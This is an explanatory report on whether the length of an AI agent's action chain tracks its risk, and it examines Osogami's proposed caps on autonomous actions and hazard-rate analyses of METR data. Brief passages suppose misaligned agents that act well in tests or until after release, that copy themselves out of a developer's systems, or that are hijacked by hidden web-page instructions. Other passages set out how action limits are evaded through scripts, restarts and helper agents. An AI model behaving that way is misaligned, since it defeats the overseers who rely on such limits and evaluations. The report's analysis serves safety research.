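# Is the length of an agent's action chain a good proxy for its risk?

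## What do the length and the risk of an agent's actions mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It runs commands, calls online services, edits files and sends messages, often through many steps that nobody approves individually. As agents work unattended for longer, some researchers propose judging or limiting their danger by the length of what they do alone. But a longer run can do less harm than a shorter one, as two invented cases show. In the first, an agent works overnight on a programming exercise in a test environment with no connection to any outside system. It issues 600 commands, many of them wrong, but they harm nobody, and the testers discard the environment in the morning. In the second, an agent with access to a company's live customer database issues a single command, which deletes the database.

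The contrast may be typical or unusual. To find out, we first have to define length and risk. People who write about agents use "length" for at least four different quantities, and "risk" can refer to a single action, a whole run or everything an agent does while deployed.

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. To let the model do more than write, developers surround it with software, called a harness or scaffold, that offers it tools such as a command line, a web browser or a connection to a payment service. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. The software developer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" before settling on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely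 enough agreed upon definition* (2025): an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The words "to achieve a goal" imply that the loop has a stopping point.

*Building effective agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. A programmer fixes the order of a workflow's steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model decides each next step based on what has just happened. Nobody can therefore predict how many steps an agent will take on an open-ended task, and developers commonly set a maximum.

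*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) puts the loop into two equations:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ)  and  mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

At step t the agent takes an action a, which depends on its latest observation o, its memory m and the underlying model θ. The agent picks actions using the rule π and then updates its memory using the rule μ. The memory update matters for safety because an error at step 4, for example, can enter the memory and affect step 5 and all later steps.

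An action, or step, is one thing an agent does that can affect its environment. In practice most researchers count tool calls, whatever each call does, so reading a file and erasing a disk each count as one. A run is everything an agent does from receiving a task to stopping, and the record of a run is its trajectory. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether agents notice risks as they work, represents a trajectory as a series of triples (the agent's written reasoning, its action, the environment's response) with no limit on their number. Many organisations will have such records anyway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, lists logs of tool calls, their parameters and their outputs among the practices that make agents auditable. A large part of the appeal of length as a measure is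 that anyone with such a log can count its lines.

### Four quantities called length

Suppose a firm has changed its name and wants the new name in all 5,000 documents of its archive. A skilled employee would need two hours to check how the documents store the name, write a script (a small program) that replaces it, test the script on copies, run it on the archive and search for any remaining uses of the old name. An agent does the job in six minutes with 15 actions. In the first 11, it reads documents, writes the script and tests it on copies. In the 12th, it runs the script on the archive, which changes 5,000 files. In the last three, it searches for remaining uses of the old name.

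| Sense of length | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain length | The number of actions an agent takes without human intervention | 15 |
| Running time | The clock time an agent works before it stops or someone stops it | 6 minutes |
| Human task time | How long a skilled person would need for the same task | 2 hours |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead the agent weighs consequences when it chooses an action | Not visible in a count: perhaps the next command, perhaps next month's invoices |

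The right-hand column doesn't include the figure of 5,000, which is what the firm would care about if the script had a bug.

Each quantity can also change while the others stay the same. If the harness pauses for an employee's approval before action 12, the run splits into chains of 11 and four actions, but the same files change. A slower computer doubles the running time and affects nothing else. An agent that edits the files one at a time needs more than 5,000 actions to get the same result. Skipping the trials on copies shortens the chain but makes the agent more dangerous.

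Public discussion confuses human task time with running time more than any other pair. The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, the human task time at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. The evaluation group METR estimates it from agents' results on a set of mostly software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long agents can act on their own. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that human completion time represents a task's complexity rather than the time one can safely leave an agent unattended.

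Elapsed time and time horizon differ widely in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its programming agent, Claude Code, worked between starting and stopping. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was a little over 45 minutes in early January 2026, when METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Anthropic rightly declines to infer one figure from the other, since the first measures elapsed time in real use and the second measures the difficulty of test tasks. It also calls elapsed time an imperfect proxy even for autonomy. A more capable model finishes the same work sooner, and so does an agent that hands parts of a job to several helper agents at once.

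Human task time also does not add up the way actions do. If an agent solves a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could have split the work. The agent's action chain may still be very long.

The planning horizon is the hardest of the four to observe. *A Capability Framework* describes planning as choosing a whole sequence of actions, a₁ to aₙ, for the best expected result. But the number of actions an agent takes does not reveal how far ahead it plans. An agent that checks a server once a minute for a day takes 1,440 actions and need not plan more than a minute ahead, while a single email may be the first step in a scheme that takes months. The agent's written reasoning may give some hint of its planning horizon.

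### Risk per action, per run and per deployment

*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. But a firm that could not survive a particular loss has good reason to give that loss more weight than multiplication would.

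Now suppose one agent takes 300 actions per run, and each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 of damage. The expected harm of a run is 300 × 0.001 × $10, or $3. Another agent takes a single action per run, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a mishap, but here a mishap costs a million dollars. Its expected harm per run is $1,000. Per run, the agent with the short chain is over 300 times as risky. If the owner of the long-chain agent starts 10,000 runs a day, however, that deployment has an expected harm of $30,000 a day, against $1,000 for a rival that runs once. So the ranking depends on the unit, and an argument about whether length tracks risk can go wrong simply because one side means a run and the other a deployment. (Expected harms add up like this even when the steps influence one another. The chance of at least one failure does not.)

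Researchers often have data for only one unit. Anthropic had its model rate the risk of 998,481 individual tool calls by customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10, but could not link the calls into runs. This is a serious gap because ordinary actions can be harmful in combination. For example, reading a file of passwords, compressing a folder and uploading an archive are each ordinary, but may amount to theft when done in that order.

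Judging a run by its final answer also fails. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes a statistical method that scores each step and then the whole trajectory to decide when to accept an agent's work. The paper also proves that keeping errors in final answers rare does not by itself keep harmful runs rare. For example, an agent can report the correct payroll total after sending the salary list to the wrong address. In runs that turn harmful, *DreamGuard* (2026), a system that screens actions before they execute, marks the first step whose proposed action would cause a concrete hazard. The run's total length does not show whether that step is the 2nd or the 200th.

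### Where the harm comes from

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Three of its categories can apply to a single agent.

In a mistake, nobody intends the harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and causes a blackout by overloading a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance. In misuse, a person intends the harm, as when a user tells the agent to attack a hospital's network. Misuse also includes attacks by outsiders, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page that the agent will read while doing legitimate work. In misalignment, the agent itself pursues aims that its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, do not share. Shah and colleagues describe this as an AI system "knowingly" causing harm against its developer's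 intent, though they use the word broadly enough to include biases the system picked up in training.

These categories overlap. For example, a misaligned agent might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. Shah and colleagues add a fourth category, structural risks, for harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. Counting one agent's actions could reveal little about those harms.

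There is little reason to expect one number to track all three sources equally well. More actions mean more openings for a mistake, other things being equal. But Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a *short* sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, so by their definition it needs hardly any length. The damage from an attack depends a good deal on what the agent can reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the agent's action space, meaning its tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. A misaligned agent might need hundreds of steps to reach its goal, or it might behave well for thousands of steps and then cause harm in one. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from the other two sources, because ordinary testing and safety engineering work against mistakes. But by severe harm they mean harm to humanity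 at large, and mistakes can still cause much smaller harms, such as the loss of a company's database.

### What a good proxy must do

A proxy is an easily measured quantity that people use in place of one that is hard to measure. AI regulation already uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, as a proxy for risk. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this choice, arguing that compute is useful because, among other reasons, it tracks risk, developers can estimate it before training starts, and it is hard to circumvent. In the questions that follow, this report applies four tests based on their reasoning to the length of an agent's action chain and to alternative proxies (irreversibility, breadth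 of permissions and the acquisition of resources).

1. *It ranks agents correctly.* A proxy need not express risk in dollars or lives. Of two agents, though, the riskier should get the higher value, and not only on average across some large and mixed collection.
2. *It holds up when other factors vary.* Longer runs might go with more harm merely because people assign longer runs to agents with wider permissions. In that case the link would vanish as soon as one compared agents with equal permissions. Links can also weaken over time: as training methods improve, a given amount of compute buys a more capable model.
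3. *One can measure it before the harm.* Nobody knows the final length of a run until it stops, but a cap on the number of actions gives an upper bound in advance. Human task time is open to estimation before the agent starts.
4. *It resists gaming.* NIST warns that measures of AI risk can be oversimplified or gamed. A developer who cuts training compute to slip under a threshold generally ends up with a weaker model, so the dodge has a price. An agent that packs 5,000 edits into one script shortens its chain and gives up nothing, and the agent in the archive did so without any wish to evade a limit.

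How strictly to apply the tests depends on what the result will be used to decide. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk, because it correlates with a model's error rate in training, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and none of these correlations is strong. They would therefore use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and base the choice of most safeguards on better evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Similarly, a measure of the length of an agent's action chain could be good enough for choosing which runs a person reviews but far too weak for declaring any of them safe.

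## Why might limiting the number of actions limit the danger?

The number of actions has to be a better proxy for risk when it is used to limit an agent than when it is used to choose runs for review, because an agent that reaches its limit has to stop. Takayuki Osogami (2025) makes the fullest case for such limits in *Position*, a paper from IBM Research about existential risk, by which he means human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. He worries most about agents that plan over long periods far better than people do, the kind that Cohen and colleagues think nobody should build. He would let agents act alone only for as many steps as experience has shown to be safe. He calls a plain cap on length "neither a novel idea nor a sufficient solution" and offers it as a baseline for other researchers to improve or replace.

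### Why not count computation or impact?

Osogami accepts that training compute was a fairly reliable guide to the abilities and risks of the language models of early 2025, most of which shared one architecture and differed mainly in size and amount of training data. He doubts that it will be adequate for agents that reason and plan while they work. Such an agent can try out many sequences of steps before it commits to one, so a model with modest training may plan very well if it gets enough computation at the time of use (inference compute).

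He thinks adding inference compute to the measure would not fix it. Researchers know less about how ability grows with inference compute, because the relationship varies with the search method, the task and the model. Several parties may run the same agent in parallel without knowing of each other, which raises the odds that one of them finds a solution that breaks an important constraint. An agent may store the results of one run and use them in another, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends. And an agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search, so the same ability then needs very little inference compute.

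He also considers impact measures, which score how much an agent changes its surroundings, for instance by whether it could still return to earlier situations. Computing one requires the state of the environment, a description of everything about it that matters. Developers can provide this in simple simulations such as grid worlds, where the agent moves around a board of squares. But nobody can completely describe the surroundings of an agent with internet access, or list in advance the features that would show a global catastrophe approaching.

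### From short sequences to long ones

Actions are easier to watch than the world, since a log of tool calls records them. Osogami turns this into a formal argument with a standard model from safety research, in which an agent moves through a series of states. In state sₜ it takes action aₜ, and the environment moves to state sₜ₊₁ with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Whether an action is safe depends on the state in which the agent takes it. Nobody can observe that state, but its probabilities follow from the starting state s₀ and all the actions since. Osogami then drops s₀ as well, because nobody can observe that either, and asks whether the bare sequence of actions is safe wherever it starts. The argument has four steps:

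1. Developers can leave out of an agent's action space anything that is dangerous on its own.
2. Actions that are harmless singly can do harm in combination, and nobody can be certain that thousands or millions of optimised actions will not.
3. Nobody can observe the full state of the world, but a developer can observe every action.
4. Regulators should therefore judge sequences of actions. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are very safe, sequences of T actions are acceptable.

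For example, if experience shows that sequences of up to 1,000 actions carry very low risk, agents may be allowed to take 1,001. If those go well for some time, the limit can rise again. An agent that reaches its limit before finishing the job may consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Developers would submit a description of the action space, the limit on autonomous operation and evidence that the agent is safe up to that limit. These requirements would slow the spread of autonomous agents, as Osogami intends. People often correct their mistakes in time because they act slowly and on a small scale, but agents can act quickly and on a large scale.

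In the March 2025 version of the paper, Osogami wanted to regulate agents by their "autonomous action sequences", and in the May version by the "extent of autonomous operations". The later phrase is broader, because autonomy can be graded without counting actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for instance, grades it by the role that an agent's user plays. In the May version, Osogami also concedes that length "is not a direct proxy for risk". Osogami claims instead that the space of dangerous sequences grows with length.

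Allowing more actions increases the number of harmful sequences an agent could carry out, but not necessarily their share of all possible sequences. Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions. It can form 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five actions, and 20⁶, or 64 million, of six. If 32 of the five-action sequences do irreversible harm, they remain harmful whatever the agent does next, so at least 32 × 20 = 640 of the six-action sequences are harmful too. The harmful share is one in 100,000 at both lengths, unless some sequences first become harmful at the sixth action, in which case it rises. Agents also do not pick sequences at random. A well-trained agent may avoid all the harmful ones, and a malicious user may deliberately direct an agent to carry one out.

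A better defence of the limit is that lowering it never adds to the outcomes an agent can bring about, and usually removes some. An agent allowed six actions can stop after five, so it can achieve everything it could with a limit of five, and some outcomes need all six. This holds even for an agent that is trying to do harm, which is the case that matters most for extinction. But it doesn't determine which of the remaining outcomes become more likely. For example, an agent that is short of actions may skip the trial on copies and run its script straight on the archive.

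### Is any single action harmless?

Osogami's examples of single actions are generating a document, searching the web and calling an outside tool. He says that such actions are harmless "under normal states". That qualification matters a lot, because a command that clears scratch files in one folder would destroy a firm's only customer records in another, and it is not very unusual for a firm to have no backup. A developer could withhold the delete command. But many agents have a command line, and "run a command" covers everything that anyone could type, so a developer can't inspect and approve it as a single action.

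Osogami can reply that he is writing about global catastrophe, which deleting a customer database would not cause. He grants that the premise fails for some action spaces, because an agent that can launch a nuclear weapon needs only one action. He says regulators should prohibit agents with access to any action of that kind. The premise is therefore plausible for extinction but false for the losses that firms usually fear, so anyone who uses the argument to limit ordinary damage cannot rely on that premise. Even for extinction, limiting the number of actions is useful only after someone has restricted which actions the agent can take.

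### Harm from harmless parts

The premise that harmless actions can combine into harm is better supported. In an example from *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), an agent could leak data in only two steps, one fewer than the password theft described earlier, by reading a database and then sending an email outside the company. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day, each under the $100 limit, and spends $270 in total. In another example from the same paper, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The system checks an account at $210,000 and lets it through. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the total to $285,000,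 but no step repeats the check.

These cases support the premise but not Osogami's use of it. He supposes that a few actions in combination are not much riskier than one, but here two or three are enough to cause harm. A cap low enough to stop them would also stop nearly all useful work. Kurady and colleagues compare the purchases to structuring, the practice of splitting a large transaction into small ones to stay under a legal threshold. The rules against structuring apply to a series of related transactions and depend on how the transactions are related, not only on how many there are. Kaptein and colleagues include a cap among their eight example policies, with a warning score that rises at every step and peaks at a set maximum. But the policy that would catch the leak is based on the sensitivity of the data the agent had already read.

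*ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent trajectories for testing whether AI systems can recognise unsafe behaviour, gives Osogami better support. It starts from the premise that risks in realistic use often emerge gradually, so tests with short trajectories underestimate the delayed ones. Its results also give a reason to favour simple action counts, which don't require judging whether a trajectory is safe. GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models tested, scored only 76.7% at making that judgement, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

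### Can anyone judge a sequence without the state?

Osogami presents a choice between observing the whole state of the world, which is impossible, and observing only actions. The monitor that Kaptein and colleagues propose falls between the two. It keeps a few facts about each run, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in experiments, but for ordinary harms those facts should be more useful than the number of steps alone. For extinction, Osogami could fairly answer that nobody knows which facts to keep.

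His decision to ignore the starting state is harder to defend. A sequence that is safe from every starting state must be safe from the worst one, and hardly any deletion would meet that standard. He suggests that the starting state may matter little in practice, as in ergodic processes, which settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they begin, but he admits that the real world is generally not like this. This weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, because every state can recur in a standard ergodic process, which rules out irreversible catastrophes.

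### One more action

In the step from T − 1 to T, it is unclear how anyone could know that all the shorter sequences are safe, or whether that knowledge would carry over to the longer ones.

For the earlier agent with 20 possible actions, a tester who tries one sequence a second would need 37 days to try every five-action sequence and 741 days to try every six-action sequence. A command line accepts far more than 20 actions. Even with only 20, the number of possible sequences of 1,000 actions, the length in Osogami's own example, has about 1,300 digits. The evidence will therefore always come from a sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a million ends in catastrophe, a tester needs about three million runs without one. Osogami also warns that agents may recognise tests and behave well in them, or act harmlessly until a date after their release. The harmless runs of an agent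 that waits in this way would count as evidence for raising its limit.

Suppose, however, that somebody did know that every five-action sequence was safe. Osogami explains in an appendix why a sixth action might then be acceptable. He imagines an unknown function g that scores the danger of a sequence, with zero or below being acceptable. He assumes that the scores of two sequences differ by no more than the distance between them, and he proposes the difference in length as a simple measure of distance. A sequence that scores −1 or lower is "strongly acceptable", because one more action can raise its score to zero at most.

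This assumption cannot be literally true. Two sequences of equal length are at distance zero, so g must be the same for both, which would make reading five files exactly as dangerous as deleting them. The obvious fix is to let g be the danger of the worst sequence of each length. The assumption then becomes that this worst-case danger increases only gradually as sequences get longer.

The induction works if each action adds a bounded amount of harm and somebody measures how much room is left. The purchasing agent may spend at most $100 at a time and $250 a day, so it can have spent up to $200 after two purchases and $300 after three. A supervisor who tracks the worst possible total sees that as little as $50 may remain after two purchases and forbids a third. A supervisor who records only whether the agent has broken the limit sees no violation after one or two purchases, concludes that two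 are very safe, and allows the third. But the amount already spent is part of the state, and Osogami wanted a method that did not need the state. Where harm does not build up gradually, as when only the last digit of a six-digit code opens a safe, even a careful supervisor has nothing to measure.

Osogami leaves his assumptions for empirical studies to verify, and he leaves regulators to decide how much to raise the limit at a time. He models his proposal on the threshold for training compute, where going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations is a tenfold increase. Going from 1,000 actions to 1,001 is an increase of 0.1%. If gathering the evidence for each additional action took a week, raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 would take 19 years, and Kaptein and colleagues already report agents whose runs have thousands of steps. Regulators would be under pressure to raise the limit faster, but with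 larger increases there is less reason to think that the new sequences resemble the old.

### Doing more with fewer actions

A limit also has to work when agents and developers have good reasons to do the same work in fewer actions. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that act by writing short programs, much as the agent in the archive did. The technique was meant to improve performance, not to evade limits, and it has since become a commercial feature. In Anthropic's developer guide *Programmatic tool calling*, one script looks up the expenses of 20 employees, which otherwise takes 20 exchanges with the model.

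A regulator could insist on counting the actions inside a script. Anthropic's system allows this for the developer's own tools. The script pauses at every call, the record shows which script made the call, and each call counts separately towards the customer's usage limits. But a script can also change or delete files with ordinary code, without calling any registered tool. Kaptein and colleagues list violations inside generated scripts among their unsolved problems. They suggest running scripts in a closed environment that reports each request the script makes to the operating system as a separate step, though nobody has yet worked out how to connect such an environment to their monitor. They also note that what counts as a step is a design choice, so two honest developers could report very different lengths for the same work.

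Osogami likewise says that how to define a single action is an open question. The second version of his paper offers a partial answer, which is to count only a designated subset of actions. A regulator might count payments, deletions and outgoing messages, but not reading or testing. An agent would then have no reason to skip checks to save actions. But somebody has to choose the subset by judging which actions have serious consequences, and that judgement then protects people at least as much as the numerical limit does. Counting a subset also doesn't help with a script unless somebody can see the payments and deletions inside it.

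Restarting is a simpler way around a limit. Osogami lets a new sequence begin after a human intervention. If clicking "continue" qualifies, ten clicks turn a limit of 1,000 actions into 11,000. He wants careful supervision at that point, but Kaptein and colleagues doubt that a reviewer facing a mass of context under time pressure does much more than rubber-stamp the work. Restarts also occur in ordinary engineering. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that long-running agents must work in separate sessions, each of which begins with no memory of the last. Its engineers therefore have the agent leave files for the next session, and the feature described in Anthropic's *Memory tool* stores such files. This lets the agent continue the same work even though a per-session action count resets to zero. A per-project count would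 be harder to evade, but only if someone can say where one project ends and another begins. Osogami raised the same difficulty with inference compute, and it is no easier to solve for actions.

A limit on actions is harder to apply when an agent can start helper agents that work in parallel. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial agents on 354 programming tasks, with and without this ability. On one group of tasks, which involved rewriting software in another programming language, Claude Code averaged 23.0 shell calls (commands to the operating system) per task when it worked alone and 232.1 when it could start helpers. It completed 42.7% of these tasks alone and 26.7% when it could start helpers. Because the tasks were the same, the tenfold difference in length reflected only how the agent organised the work. In another run, the agent Kimi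 Code started 20 helpers within 11 seconds. If a limit of 100 actions applied to each agent separately, those 21 agents could take 2,100 actions in total.

Osogami foresees this and would count the actions of all cooperating agents together, as a graph that records which actions led to which. He would accept a graph of N actions once all graphs of N − 1 actions are known to be very safe. The induction is no sounder for graphs, and there is more to test, because two agents that take five actions each can interleave them in 252 orders. But a joint count removes the advantage of splitting the work, as long as somebody can keep the count. A central controller can keep it for its own helpers, while agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance, such as those of two firms that respond to each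 other's prices.

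## Does the chance of failure grow with every step?

Osogami's limit concerns everything an agent could do with more actions, including what it could do on purpose. A more familiar worry about long chains is that every action is another chance to make a mistake, so even a careful agent should eventually fail by accident. Researchers who have compared this argument with real runs find that it holds only under conditions that agents often do not meet.

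### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps and an agent gets each step wrong with probability p. Suppose also that an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at another, and that a single error ruins the task. The agent gets the first step right with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p)², and all of them with probability

P(success) = (1 − p)ⁿ

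An agent that errs on average once in a hundred steps therefore completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about four times in 100,000.

The formula can also be solved for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s, which gives n = ln s / ln(1 − p). For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps if the agent errs once in a hundred steps and 693 if it errs once in a thousand. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw the optimistic conclusion that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, which looks trivial in a test of single steps, makes the agent capable of tasks ten times as long.

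Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Meta, argued in a March 2023 debate that long answers from language models would almost always be wrong. The models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and he took p to be the chance that any token makes the answer wrong. On one slide he called such models "doomed". A year later, in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) repeated the formula and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

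Models have since become far better at long tasks while still producing one token after another. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers in a single answer and be right at least 80% of the time. By LeCun's formula, that requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 per number. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. LeCun could reply that training models to reason at length and giving them tools amounts to a redesign. But if so, his formula applies only to systems that cannot notice or repair their errors, rather than to every system that generates text token by token.

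Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies the same weakness. The algebra is correct, but it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model in which a system can go off track and come back. If an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off, a 20% chance per step of returning, it has about a 95% chance of being on track after 100 steps, although its chance of never having erred is only 37%. The chance of being on track stays at about 95% however long the task becomes, because departures and returns balance out. Whether the chance of failure grows with every step therefore depends at least as much on recovery as on the error rate.

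### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied the compounding argument to METR's data on agents. He used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task given no failure so far. In the simplest model, the hazard rate is constant. For example, a radioactive atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next year than a newly formed one.

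An agent with a constant hazard rate has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks should succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work by repeating itself. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

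The model follows naturally if a task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them. The subtasks can differ in length and difficulty, as long as an hour's work carries the same risk whether it is counted as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. If the model is right, an agent's 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is roughly 0.5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR had measured horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise.

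Ord's hazard rate is the chance of failure per minute of human task time, meaning the time a person would need for the task, and it does not convert into a chance of failure per action. Updating the firm's archive is a two-hour task whether an agent does it in 15 actions or in thousands, so Ord's curve would give two such agents with the same half-life the same chance of success. METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how difficult a task is for a model. Even a perfect fit to these data would show that agents fail more often at tasks that take people longer, not that each further action adds risk.

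### A hazard rate that seems to fall

Ord had noticed that people did not fit his model. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their hazard rate had been constant, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

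In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change over the course of a task. If T is the human task time at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve is

P(success at a task of length t) = 0.5^((t/T)ᵏ)

The exponent k is the shape parameter. At k = 1 the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. Above 1 the hazard rate rises, as it does for a machine that wears out, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord reads them as clustering around 0.6, with people at about 0.37. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives Hamilton's range for the most advanced models as 0.6 to 0.9.

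The table gives the predicted chance of success for three curve shapes, all with a 50% chance at one hour. The predictions differ greatly at both ends of the curve.

| Human task time | Shape 1 (constant hazard rate) | Shape 0.6 (agents, on Ord's reading) | Shape 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

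With a shape parameter of 0.6, an agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than Ord first thought. He changed his mind because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him because, as he noted, a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 predicts more success on long tasks than a constant hazard rate with the same half-way point, but less on short ones. If an agent succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks, a constant hazard rate implies that it succeeds at least 99% of the time at tasks of up to 52 seconds. On the Weibull, that limit is about three seconds. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, has the form 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ), where b sets how steeply success falls. It fits the data about as well as the Weibull, and Ord reports that Hamilton found it slightly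 better. METR also tested both curves by hiding a family of related tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results on the hidden family, and they did similarly well. Yet the 99% horizon is about 20 times longer on the log-logistic than on the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

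This matters because a firm that hands its payroll to an agent cares about the 99% horizon and has little use for the 50% one. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, since a good estimate would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort it. Agents also occasionally fail trivial tasks, and those failures affect the fit of the whole curve. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate of its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered data described a strictly better agent. The log-logistic curve had declined too gently in order to fit the failures on short tasks, which made the agent look better on long ones.

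### Steadier agents or easier tasks?

METR's curve compares different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a shape below 1 even if no agent becomes steadier as it works. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. The shape alone therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes steadier, for instance by coming to understand the task in the first hour.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's hazard rate appear to fall even if it is constant on each kind. For example, an agent might have a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. On one-hour tasks, it would succeed at 92% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 49% overall. Its overall success rate would be 42% on two-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. Someone who saw only the overall figures would expect about 24% and 6% from a constant hazard rate,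 and would conclude that the hazard rate had fallen. The overall rate declines slowly because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour, so most of its remaining successes are on easy tasks, where its success rate falls slowly.

METR's data contain such a mixture. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at around a third, failed every time at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, it would have succeeded in six runs out of six on fewer than 2% of them. Most of the uncertainty about whether GPT-5 will complete a two-hour task therefore comes from not knowing which task it is.

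Zhao expanded Ord's footnote into a proof that any log-logistic curve with b no greater than 1 can arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. If the tasks vary enough in difficulty, the same curve can arise even from tasks with rising hazard rates. Ord's February 2026 title is therefore stronger than his evidence. Hamilton's result describes how success declines across tasks of different lengths, but we can't infer from it what happens within a run.

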